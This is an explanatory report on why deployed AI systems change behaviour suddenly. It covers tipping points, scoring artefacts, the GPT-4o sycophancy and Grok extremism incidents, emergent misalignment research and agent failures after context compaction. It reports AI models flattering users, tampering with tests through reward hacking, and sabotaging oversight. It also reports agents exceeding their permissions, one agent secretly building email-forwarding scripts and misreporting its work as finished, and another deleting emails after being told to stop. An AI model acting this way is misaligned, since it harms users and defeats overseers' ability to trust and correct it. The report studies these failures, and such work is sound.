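# Sudden and unexpected behaviour in deployed AI systems: causes, warning signs and limits

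## What counts as sudden and unexpected behaviour in a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, such as one that answers customers' questions, writes software or ranks job applications. Such a system usually behaves much the same from one week to the next. Occasionally its behaviour changes a lot in a short time, and sometimes the change surprises even its developer. This can happen within a single conversation, after an update, or when many systems interact.

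Most of the systems in question are language models. A language model takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It adds one of the high-scoring tokens to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model's input at any given moment is called its context, and includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools. Each token the model produces also becomes part of the context, so an early word can affect every later one. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Replies vary because the context changes and because the choice among likely tokens is partly random.

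A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act through tools. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. Most steps change nothing outside the loop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run of 98 actions in which the agent changed the outside world only twice, when it renamed an account and when it sent a message to the wrong person.

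Developers first train these models to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In alignment training, people then rate the model's answers, or the developer writes down principles for judging them, and further training adjusts the weights to make well-rated kinds of answer more likely. Nobody writes the behaviour out as rules at any stage. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Explainability, which they call interpretability, aims to close that gap by finding out why a model produced an output. Some methods do this by reading the numbers the model computes along the way.

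The model is only one part of a deployment. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, describes the rest as an ecosystem made up of the institutions that use the AI, their objectives, the surrounding infrastructure, and the legal and social setting. Users, tools and other AI systems are also part of it. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology of AI risk*, use the term more literally and derive three indicators of AI risk from the population and ecosystem models of theoretical ecology. On either reading, a change in one part can alter the system's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

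### Sudden without unexpected, unexpected without sudden

A system's behaviour is sudden when it changes a lot over a short time or after a small change in conditions. It is unexpected when the developer's tests and forecasts gave no reason to anticipate it. Because unexpectedness depends on what people knew beforehand, better testing can make a sudden change expected without altering the change itself.

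Suppose a bank edits its assistant's instructions so that the assistant stops discussing investments. The replies change within a minute, as everyone who approved the edit knew they would, so the change is sudden but expected. Behaviour can also be unexpected without being sudden. Terren describes a hiring tool that met its technical standards but ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. It had learned the pattern from past hiring decisions and presumably applied it from the first day, but people only found out later.

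Sudden failures can also have slow causes. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that writers on loss of control distinguish a quick, overt takeover from an accumulative one, in which weaknesses build up until some trigger point and control is then lost. The trouble may therefore have begun well before anything visibly broke.

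### Four sources of apparent suddenness

A jump in a system's recorded behaviour may come from a tipping point inside the system, an abrupt change in its input, a rare behaviour appearing for the first time, or the scoring method. These causes look alike on a chart but call for different responses.

The idea of a tipping point comes from the study of complex systems. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) defines it generically as a state in which a small change in parameters can lead to a significant change in the system's properties. Two further conditions often accompany this definition: the change in the system is abrupt, and reversing the parameter change does not restore the old state. Several mathematical mechanisms fit this description. In a system with many parts, one part can tip before another and set off a cascade.

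*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) works through an example small enough to follow by hand, in which a toy language model always emits the symbol that scores highest given the sequence so far. A stands for neutral output, B for correct output and D for harmful output. Starting from the prompt ACCA, A beats B by 0.133 to 0.112, so the model adds an A. At the next step A leads by less than 0.001, and the model adds another A. B then leads by 0.187 to 0.175, and the output switches to correct. After six Bs, D overtakes B by 0.477 to 0.472 and the harmful output starts. Both switches happen because the scores change gradually as the sequence grows, with no change to the model and no new input from a user.

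Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derived a formula for the step at which such a flip occurs in a simplified model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens. In the case they analyse, good output is metastable, meaning that it can persist for a long time, but once bad output starts, it continues. A follow-up, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), compared predictions with observed tipping across 18 combinations of model and prompt. The predicted pattern held in 15 of the 16 cases that were not close to the boundary. In two of the 18, both involving negation, the formula classed output as bad although every sentence in it was good in meaning. The set of prompts is small and the theory treats a many-layered model as one effective unit, so the work is better evidence that such tipping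 points exist than of how often they cause problems in use.

A system without a tipping point will still change suddenly if its input does. When a developer rewrites the standing instructions, swaps in a new model version or connects a new tool, every later conversation starts from different conditions. The 2025 shifts in the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok followed changes of this kind, though that doesn't establish whether the models responded in proportion. The input can also change by accident. Software that runs agents often compresses a long context, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that this may drop safety constraints set at the start because the task hasn't required them since. The agent then works from different instructions than it did one step earlier. If restoring the old input brings back the old behaviour, the input was probably the whole cause. If it doesn't,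 a tipping point becomes a more likely explanation.

Rare behaviour can seem sudden even when nothing has changed. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a million, a developer who tests the model on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service with ten million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily, and the first published example will make the system look as if it went wrong overnight, although the fault is no more frequent than before. Barez and colleagues describe a statistical method by Jones and others (2025) that takes the highest probabilities of harmful output in a small sample of queries and extrapolates the risk to query volumes up to a thousand times larger. Where the method works, such a fault is no longer unexpected, although the person who encounters it will still find it sudden.

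### How scoring can make a jump

Suppose an agent's task has 20 steps, and the agent passes only if it gets every step right. If each step succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, the pass rate is that probability raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per step | Tasks passed | Wrong steps per task, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
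| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 |

When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the agent goes from usually failing the task to usually passing it, while the average number of wrong steps falls only from two to 0.2. Conversely, an update that lowers accuracy from 99% to 90% per step makes a dependable agent look as if it had collapsed.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. If *p* is the accuracy per step and *s* is the success rate, the number of steps is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a success rate of 50%, the length is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

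All this assumes that an agent's steps are independent and equally accurate, which is not true of real agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that accuracy changes over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* treats independent errors as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. It points to an alternative in which runs either go well or fail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the failures. Some collapses will therefore still appear however the runs are scored.

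A jump in the pass rate can matter even when it is an artefact. A customer who needs all 20 steps right goes from a useless product to a useful one. But the jump is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

### The argument over emergent abilities

This point also came up when researchers debated whether larger models acquire abilities all at once. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model family has an emergent ability when its smaller models perform at chance on a task, but performance rises well above chance past a certain scale. This raised the safety concern that a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

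In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose the chance of getting a single token right rises smoothly with model size. The chance of getting *L* tokens right in a row is that chance to the power *L*, which can stay near zero and then rise steeply. They checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Ability appeared abruptly when they scored exact answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to reach the right answer. With more test questions, even the small models beat chance on exact answers.

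They then examined the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of test tasks. More than 92% of these appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. They could also produce apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a suitable cut-off. They concluded that some claimed abilities looked like mirages, but they did not rule out real ones.

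Later replies have mostly accepted the arithmetic but disputed how widely it applies. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted performance against training loss, the model's average error at predicting text. On eight of twelve test sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which cover examinations and mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. They repeated the analysis with continuous measures for the two examination sets, and the threshold remained. Past the threshold, though, performance improved gradually rather than in a leap. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so it does not carry over to other models.

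*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under other measures, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps remain. It also questions the numerical test for emergence, which requires the total rise in score to be about 100 times the typical rise between neighbouring model sizes. If four successively larger models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise would be only 8.5 times the typical one, though most people would call the last step a jump.

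Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report results that complicate both views in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the same small model hundreds of times with different random starting points. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, runs that had learnt the skill and runs that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they may get a run from the low cluster and then one from the high cluster, and report a breakthrough. The clusters remained when the team used a continuous measure. They also appeared when the team partly reset a language model of half a billion parameters (weights) and retrained it 80 times. With a tenth of the training data devoted to a multiple-choice examination, some runs stayed near 0% and others reached 25% or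 more. On this account, the jump is real for each model, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures during training, though only in small models. In a 2026 survey of the dispute, Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported cases, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in internal mechanism. They also warn that a sharp change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a sudden change inside the model, because in controlled experiments many components have changed gradually while their combined effect on behaviour was sharp.

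This literature compares models of different sizes, or one model at different stages of training. It does not show that a deployed model's behaviour will change suddenly, but its approach to measurement still applies. When a pass rate drops, evaluators should check a graded score of the same outputs before concluding that the system itself has changed.

### Harm and misalignment

Sudden behaviour attracts attention mostly because it can do damage, but damage does not prove that the system was misaligned. Harm and misalignment can each occur without the other, because harm is an outcome in the world, while misalignment is a gap between what a system does and what its developers and users intend, judged by a target they fixed beforehand.

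Barrett and colleagues draw on a school of safety engineering that regards a system as safe while it stays within set constraints, and that traces accidents to interactions between parts as well as to broken parts. They point out that every AI component may operate exactly as its developers trained it and the whole system may still reach a hazardous state. Terren's example is a social media platform's recommender system, which holds people's attention as its builders intended, and in doing so amplifies polarisation and misinformation. The recommender is aligned with the platform's target, but someone who took the users' considered wishes as the target might disagree. The target therefore has to be set before the outcome is known. Otherwise every accident could be called misalignment in hindsight, and the claim that aligned systems cause no accidents would be true by definition.

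A misaligned system can also do no damage. The Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July both exceeded their permitted limits and caused harm.

Many cases are hard to classify. In one evaluation that Anthropic had mistakenly left connected to the internet, its model Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Much of the fault lay in the internet connection. Whether the model was also misaligned depends on whether its developers were aiming for a model that would notice the business was real.

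The distinction also affects which incidents are counted. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, 2026, according to the same newspaper. Such a count does not by itself show how many of the incidents hurt anyone, and it would leave out an accident caused by a system that did exactly what its operators had asked.

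## Why can a small change by the developer alter a model's whole behaviour?

Developers change deployed models mainly by training them further, which alters their weights, or by changing the text they receive, which does not. OpenAI trained GPT-4o further in April 2025, and xAI changed the text given to Grok that July. OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update, and xAI had not meant to change Grok's instructions at all. Both companies tested their systems before release but had to reverse the changes within days.

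### Flattery in GPT-4o

The April update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The new version reached users between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to soften that behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users saw the change all at once because OpenAI had swapped one model for another, but the behaviour had developed earlier, during training.

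That training used reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training favours those that score highly. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first explanation, which a user reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

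A modest change in the rewards can have a large effect on what a model learns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64. The order reverses at about 29%, so moving the share from 28% to 30% barely changes either total but makes training favour the flattering answer. Training then reinforces that preference thousands of times.

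OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the model's sycophancy partly because none of them measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but users' approval is a weak safeguard against sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched. It has since said that behaviour problems will block a launch even when the results look good, which in effect sets a limit on updates in advance.

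### Extremist posts from Grok

Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated some of the code that prepares Grok's input, and the update added outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes the antisemitic replies, praise for Hitler and Nazi references that followed. xAI noticed the posts the next morning and switched Grok off on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

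xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and traced the behaviour to three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. None of these asks for extremism. But in a thread that already contained hate speech, matching the tone meant adding more of it. That explanation fits some of the posts better than others, since Engadget noted that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting.

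According to a copy of xAI's full statement on the page *groks instructies*, the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and other services using Grok models were unaffected. xAI deleted the added instructions and simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies to confirm that the problem was gone. This recovery suggests that the input caused the fault, rather than a tipping point in the model.

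Outsiders have reason to treat the details of xAI's explanation with caution. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, a few days before the incident. The new text told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI did not blame that edit in its statement. It did blame the line about offending people, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published instructions. The line may have come from older, unpublished text, but nobody outside the company can check.

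xAI normally tests a new language model first by itself and then together with Grok's instructions and tools. Those tests would catch a fault in the model or in the instructions that the testers had in front of them. The July fault came in through a separate piece of code, and xAI has not said whether anyone ran the same tests on that update. Its remedies included additional checks before release and better monitoring.

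### Narrow training, broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues directly tested whether the effects of training a model on one narrow task can spread to unrelated behaviour, in a study that *Nature* published in January 2026. The GPT-4o and Grok incidents don't show whether this happens, because several things changed at once in GPT-4o and Grok's instructions openly invited a change of tone.

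Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

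According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), their control experiments did not produce the effect when the model was fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. Further training alone was therefore not responsible, and the flawed code had this effect only when the model supplied it to someone who had not asked for flaws.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions Betley's team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. Both rates are well above the original model's, but neither is an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

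In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the effect was not limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when skimming the data, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

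The same team mixed good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code the threshold was 75% insecure data. A few careless mistakes in a training set would not have caused misalignment in these tests, though the team notes that deliberate data poisoning can work with much smaller shares. Most of the data was also synthetic. When the team used ordinary human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The experiments show that narrow training can cause broad misalignment, but not that routine fine-tuning often does.

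### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning can change which persona, or character, a model adopts. A language model first learns from text by many kinds of writers and about many kinds of characters, and it becomes able to imitate them. Alignment training then makes the helpful assistant its usual character. On this account, fine-tuning on bad answers, such as insecure code, strengthens a different character that the model can already imitate. This fits the training examples because that character would write insecure code, but it would also give bad advice about money and medicine.

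Wang and colleagues found support for this when they used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A grader returns only one number for each answer, so it cannot give the model a detailed description of a malicious character. The model still became broadly misaligned in many cases, which suggests that training had drawn on something already present in it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or similar characters.

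The team then compared GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, each corresponding to a direction in the space of activations. Out of 2.1 million features, the team picked 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning and tested each by adding it to the original model's activations. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team changed the feature directly and saw the behaviour change.

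*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four models whose weights are public. Adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Such characters would come from this kind of text if the persona account is right.

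A narrow rule, such as "write insecure code but otherwise behave normally", would fit the examples as well as a whole character does. Training may strengthen the whole character instead because of the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to a blog post, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), the broad solution reached a lower loss and held up better when they disturbed it. The post also reports that experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict emergent misalignment. A blog is a weak source for either result, but the first result agrees with Wang and colleagues' reasoning that a bad persona lowers the loss because it makes the bad examples more probable.

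Suppose a model's answers come from two characters, a careful one that writes insecure code 5% of the time and a malicious one that does so 90% of the time. The malicious character starts with a 1% share. If each insecure answer in training counts as evidence about which character is writing, each one multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 90/5, or 18. But if the user has asked for flawed code to use in a security class, both characters would comply equally often, so the examples provide no evidence about character and the shares don't change.

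| Insecure examples seen | Malicious share, ordinary request | Malicious share, request for a class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 15% | 1% |
| 2 | 77% | 1% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% |

Real fine-tuning adjusts the weights in many small steps, so it takes far more than three examples and does not follow this rule exactly. But the calculation matches the result for educational code, and it shows how steady evidence can produce a rapid change. Although every example carries the same information, the second moves the share by 62 percentage points and the third by only 21.

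A rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens earlier alignment training, so behaviour which that training had suppressed returns. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which started out better aligned deteriorated more, which fits this explanation, though they concede that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' results count against it as the full explanation. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This version had little safety training to lose, so something else must have changed.

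### Does the shift happen suddenly during training?

To study the timing, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with a very small addition to a model (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Their simplest method freezes the model's weights and trains two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, alongside one of its weight matrices, *W*. For an input *x*, that part of the model normally computes *Wx*, but with the addition it computes *Wx* + *s*(*a*·*x*)*b*, where *s* is a fixed scale. The list *a* determines how strongly an input triggers the addition, and *b* determines the direction in which it pushes the model's activations. Because there are so few numbers to train, researchers can follow the direction of *b* from one training step to the next.

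*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, summarises the finding that the direction for misalignment emerged within a narrow window of training steps. The transition appeared both in the model's trained parameters and in how misalignment scaled. Physicists call such an abrupt reorganisation a phase transition, and many researchers in this field have borrowed the term.

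A model's behaviour can change later than its internals. Schreiber and Goldstein's theoretical paper describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly each batch of examples pushes on the weights, peaked well before the model's behaviour shifted. Schreiber and Goldstein add that, in this analysis, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Wang and colleagues saw a similar gap when they varied the share of bad examples. At 5%, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the model still scored zero on tests for misalignment.

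In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) could not reliably reproduce the internal transition. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned. To detect sharp turns in training, they compared the trained numbers at each step, *v*(*t*), with those five steps earlier and later. They did this by computing the cosine of the angle between *v*(*t*−5) − *v*(*t*) and *v*(*t*+5) − *v*(*t*), which is −1 if training is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has doubled back. The cosine spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. In later rounds of training, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse.

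This is a partial failure to replicate, on one main model and mostly one dataset. Rao and colleagues also tested behaviour at far fewer points than they tracked the internal numbers, so they might have missed a brief period when the two changed together. Still, their result means we can't safely assume that a sharp internal turn marks the moment when a model becomes misaligned. They also point out that alignment has no smooth, calibrated scale. In their own tests, an answer counted as misaligned if another model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. A cut-off like this can again make a gradual decline look like a jump.

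Work on very small models offers cleaner evidence that a model can change abruptly during training, though none of it concerns misbehaviour. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* followed a model with 3.6 million weights as it learned to write one character at a time from a collection of Shakespeare's text. The average length of its words, the number it spelled correctly and the variety of its vocabulary all changed together at one point in training, when it began to produce coherent words instead of fragments. The ordinary loss curve showed nothing unusual at that point. All these measures describe the model's output, so they cannot show whether its internal workings changed at the same time.

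Studies of "grokking" come closer to that question. In the original experiments by Power and colleagues, small networks learned to answer arithmetic problems they had seen in training but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly solved the new problems too. Agarwal and colleagues later found that the internal structure needed for the general solution had formed gradually while test scores stayed flat. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel offer a mathematical account in which memorising and generalising are two stable states. As training goes on, generalising becomes the more stable state and the network jumps to it, which would be a tipping point in the strict sense. Betley and colleagues drew an analogy between grokking and emergent misalignment, but nobody has yet shown that the same mathematics describes both.

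### How far the effect replicates

In the broadest replication so far, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o and of 12 open models on secure code and another on insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one, which separates the effect of bad examples from the slight damage that any fine-tuning can do. They replaced the original eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how the speaker would respond to a betrayal, and had another model rate the completions.

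GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), did so in both training runs. Three more did so in one run. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. If that trend continues, results from small models, which take less compute to study, will understate the risk in large ones.

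The training data matters at least as much as the model's size. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned by the same test. This is partly to be expected, because the test's questions about harm and safety overlap far more with medical advice than with code. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found that one model, Qwen3-32B, showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice.

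The benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) compared eight open models on eight kinds of misbehaviour and found that their susceptibility covered almost the whole range of its scale. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but newer models were not consistently better. Two of the models also lost more than five percentage points of general capability during fine-tuning. Such a loss can be mistaken for misalignment, because a less capable model may score worse on a test of conduct without any change in its disposition. None of these studies covers the largest commercial models of 2026, so their susceptibility is unknown.

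Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can usually avoid the effect by stopping training earlier. They saved copies of each model throughout a training run of about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 with almost no change in alignment, which then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven affected runs, a copy that had learned at least 90% of the task showed no statistically significant misalignment, though some may have gone undetected. The approach failed with medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and no copy had learned 90% of the task without it.

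A company that fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service may not have access to intermediate copies. For such cases, Schreiber and Goldstein tried reducing each training step to 3% of its default size. This removed about three quarters of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept almost all of its performance on the task.

A little retraining can also seem to repair a model, but the repair may not last. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it was unrelated to the original fault. Rao and colleagues at first saw an equally fast recovery, after only 40 good examples, and their model then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the good answers in their data were much longer than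 the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again, so part of what had looked like a lasting repair came from the length of the answers.

### When a model learns to cheat in training

In all these experiments, researchers supplied the bad examples on purpose. Models can also develop bad behaviour on their own through reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. A model asked to fix a program might tamper with the tests so that the faulty program passes. If the cheating goes undetected, reinforcement learning strengthens it.

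Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) that a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also began to misbehave broadly, in ways nobody had trained it to. Ordinary alignment training then improved its behaviour in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations could have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed the model.

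Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a narrower effect. Models they trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on the main test for broad misalignment. That test covers malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, so it could miss a model that mostly lies about its own work. The toxic persona feature was also more active in a cheating model, even though the model scored 0%. Taylor and colleagues, whose work Schreiber and Goldstein summarise, did see broader misalignment after training models to cheat on harmless tasks, but found the effect weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models. Training a model to cheat can evidently change its other behaviour, but how much seems to depend on the model, the tasks and the test.

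One remedy is to change what the training prompt says about the cheating. Anthropic found that the misbehaviour spread less when the prompt presented cheating as acceptable. The persona account offers the same explanation for this as for why educational insecure code did no harm. If the instructions permit a shortcut, taking it is no longer a sign of a dishonest character, so training is less likely to strengthen one. The model may still learn to cheat, but the cheating has less effect on the rest of its behaviour.

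Tan and colleagues (2025) call this approach inoculation prompting. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from about 20% to about 3%, but that targeted prompts could bring much of it back. A model treated this way may therefore behave well in most conversations and still misbehave when certain text appears in its context.

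## Why can a model change course within one conversation or task?

In October 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model, which was still in training and working as an agent, to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the model abandoned the document and wrote the scripts mentioned earlier, which would have secretly copied outgoing email to an outside address. It never ran them, and the episode did not affect customers. OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught the behaviour, and the company published a report on 18 November.

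An agent working on a fitness document changed course just after compaction, the step in which the software replaces a long context with a summary to make room. According to KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026), the summary was accurate and still gave the fitness document as the task. The agent nevertheless began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned. When it found none, it assumed that a colleague had rebuilt its working environment and started writing a helper that would add a hidden recipient to an email about costs. In its written reasoning, it called this recipient an "attacker".

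The agent then nearly corrected itself. It looked up the original request and recognised that the request had nothing to do with email, but it attributed the mismatch to an oddity of the test environment and carried on. Its final message presented the email work as finished, and it never delivered the document. *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) gives much the same account, though both articles rely on OpenAI's own description of the case.

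OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. The Hindustan Times quotes the company as "uncertain" about this. Such training shows a model many planted instructions, so the model may have learned to produce them as well as resist them. That would fit the word "attacker", but it is a guess. KIberblick reports that OpenAI removed one such dataset from training but does not regard it as the sole cause, because models trained without it had behaved similarly. The company found eight similar cases in the same training run. OpenAI also notes in its report that Anthropic has described Claude Opus 5.5 spontaneously writing its own prompt injections, but OpenAI does not consider a common cause established.

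### What a summary can lose or add

Compaction can also do harm by dropping an instruction, as *The Horizon Gap* warned. In a case from real use in February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to the Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails without asking and continued after she told it to stop. She had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

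The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. This reply is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction, which put it back into the context.

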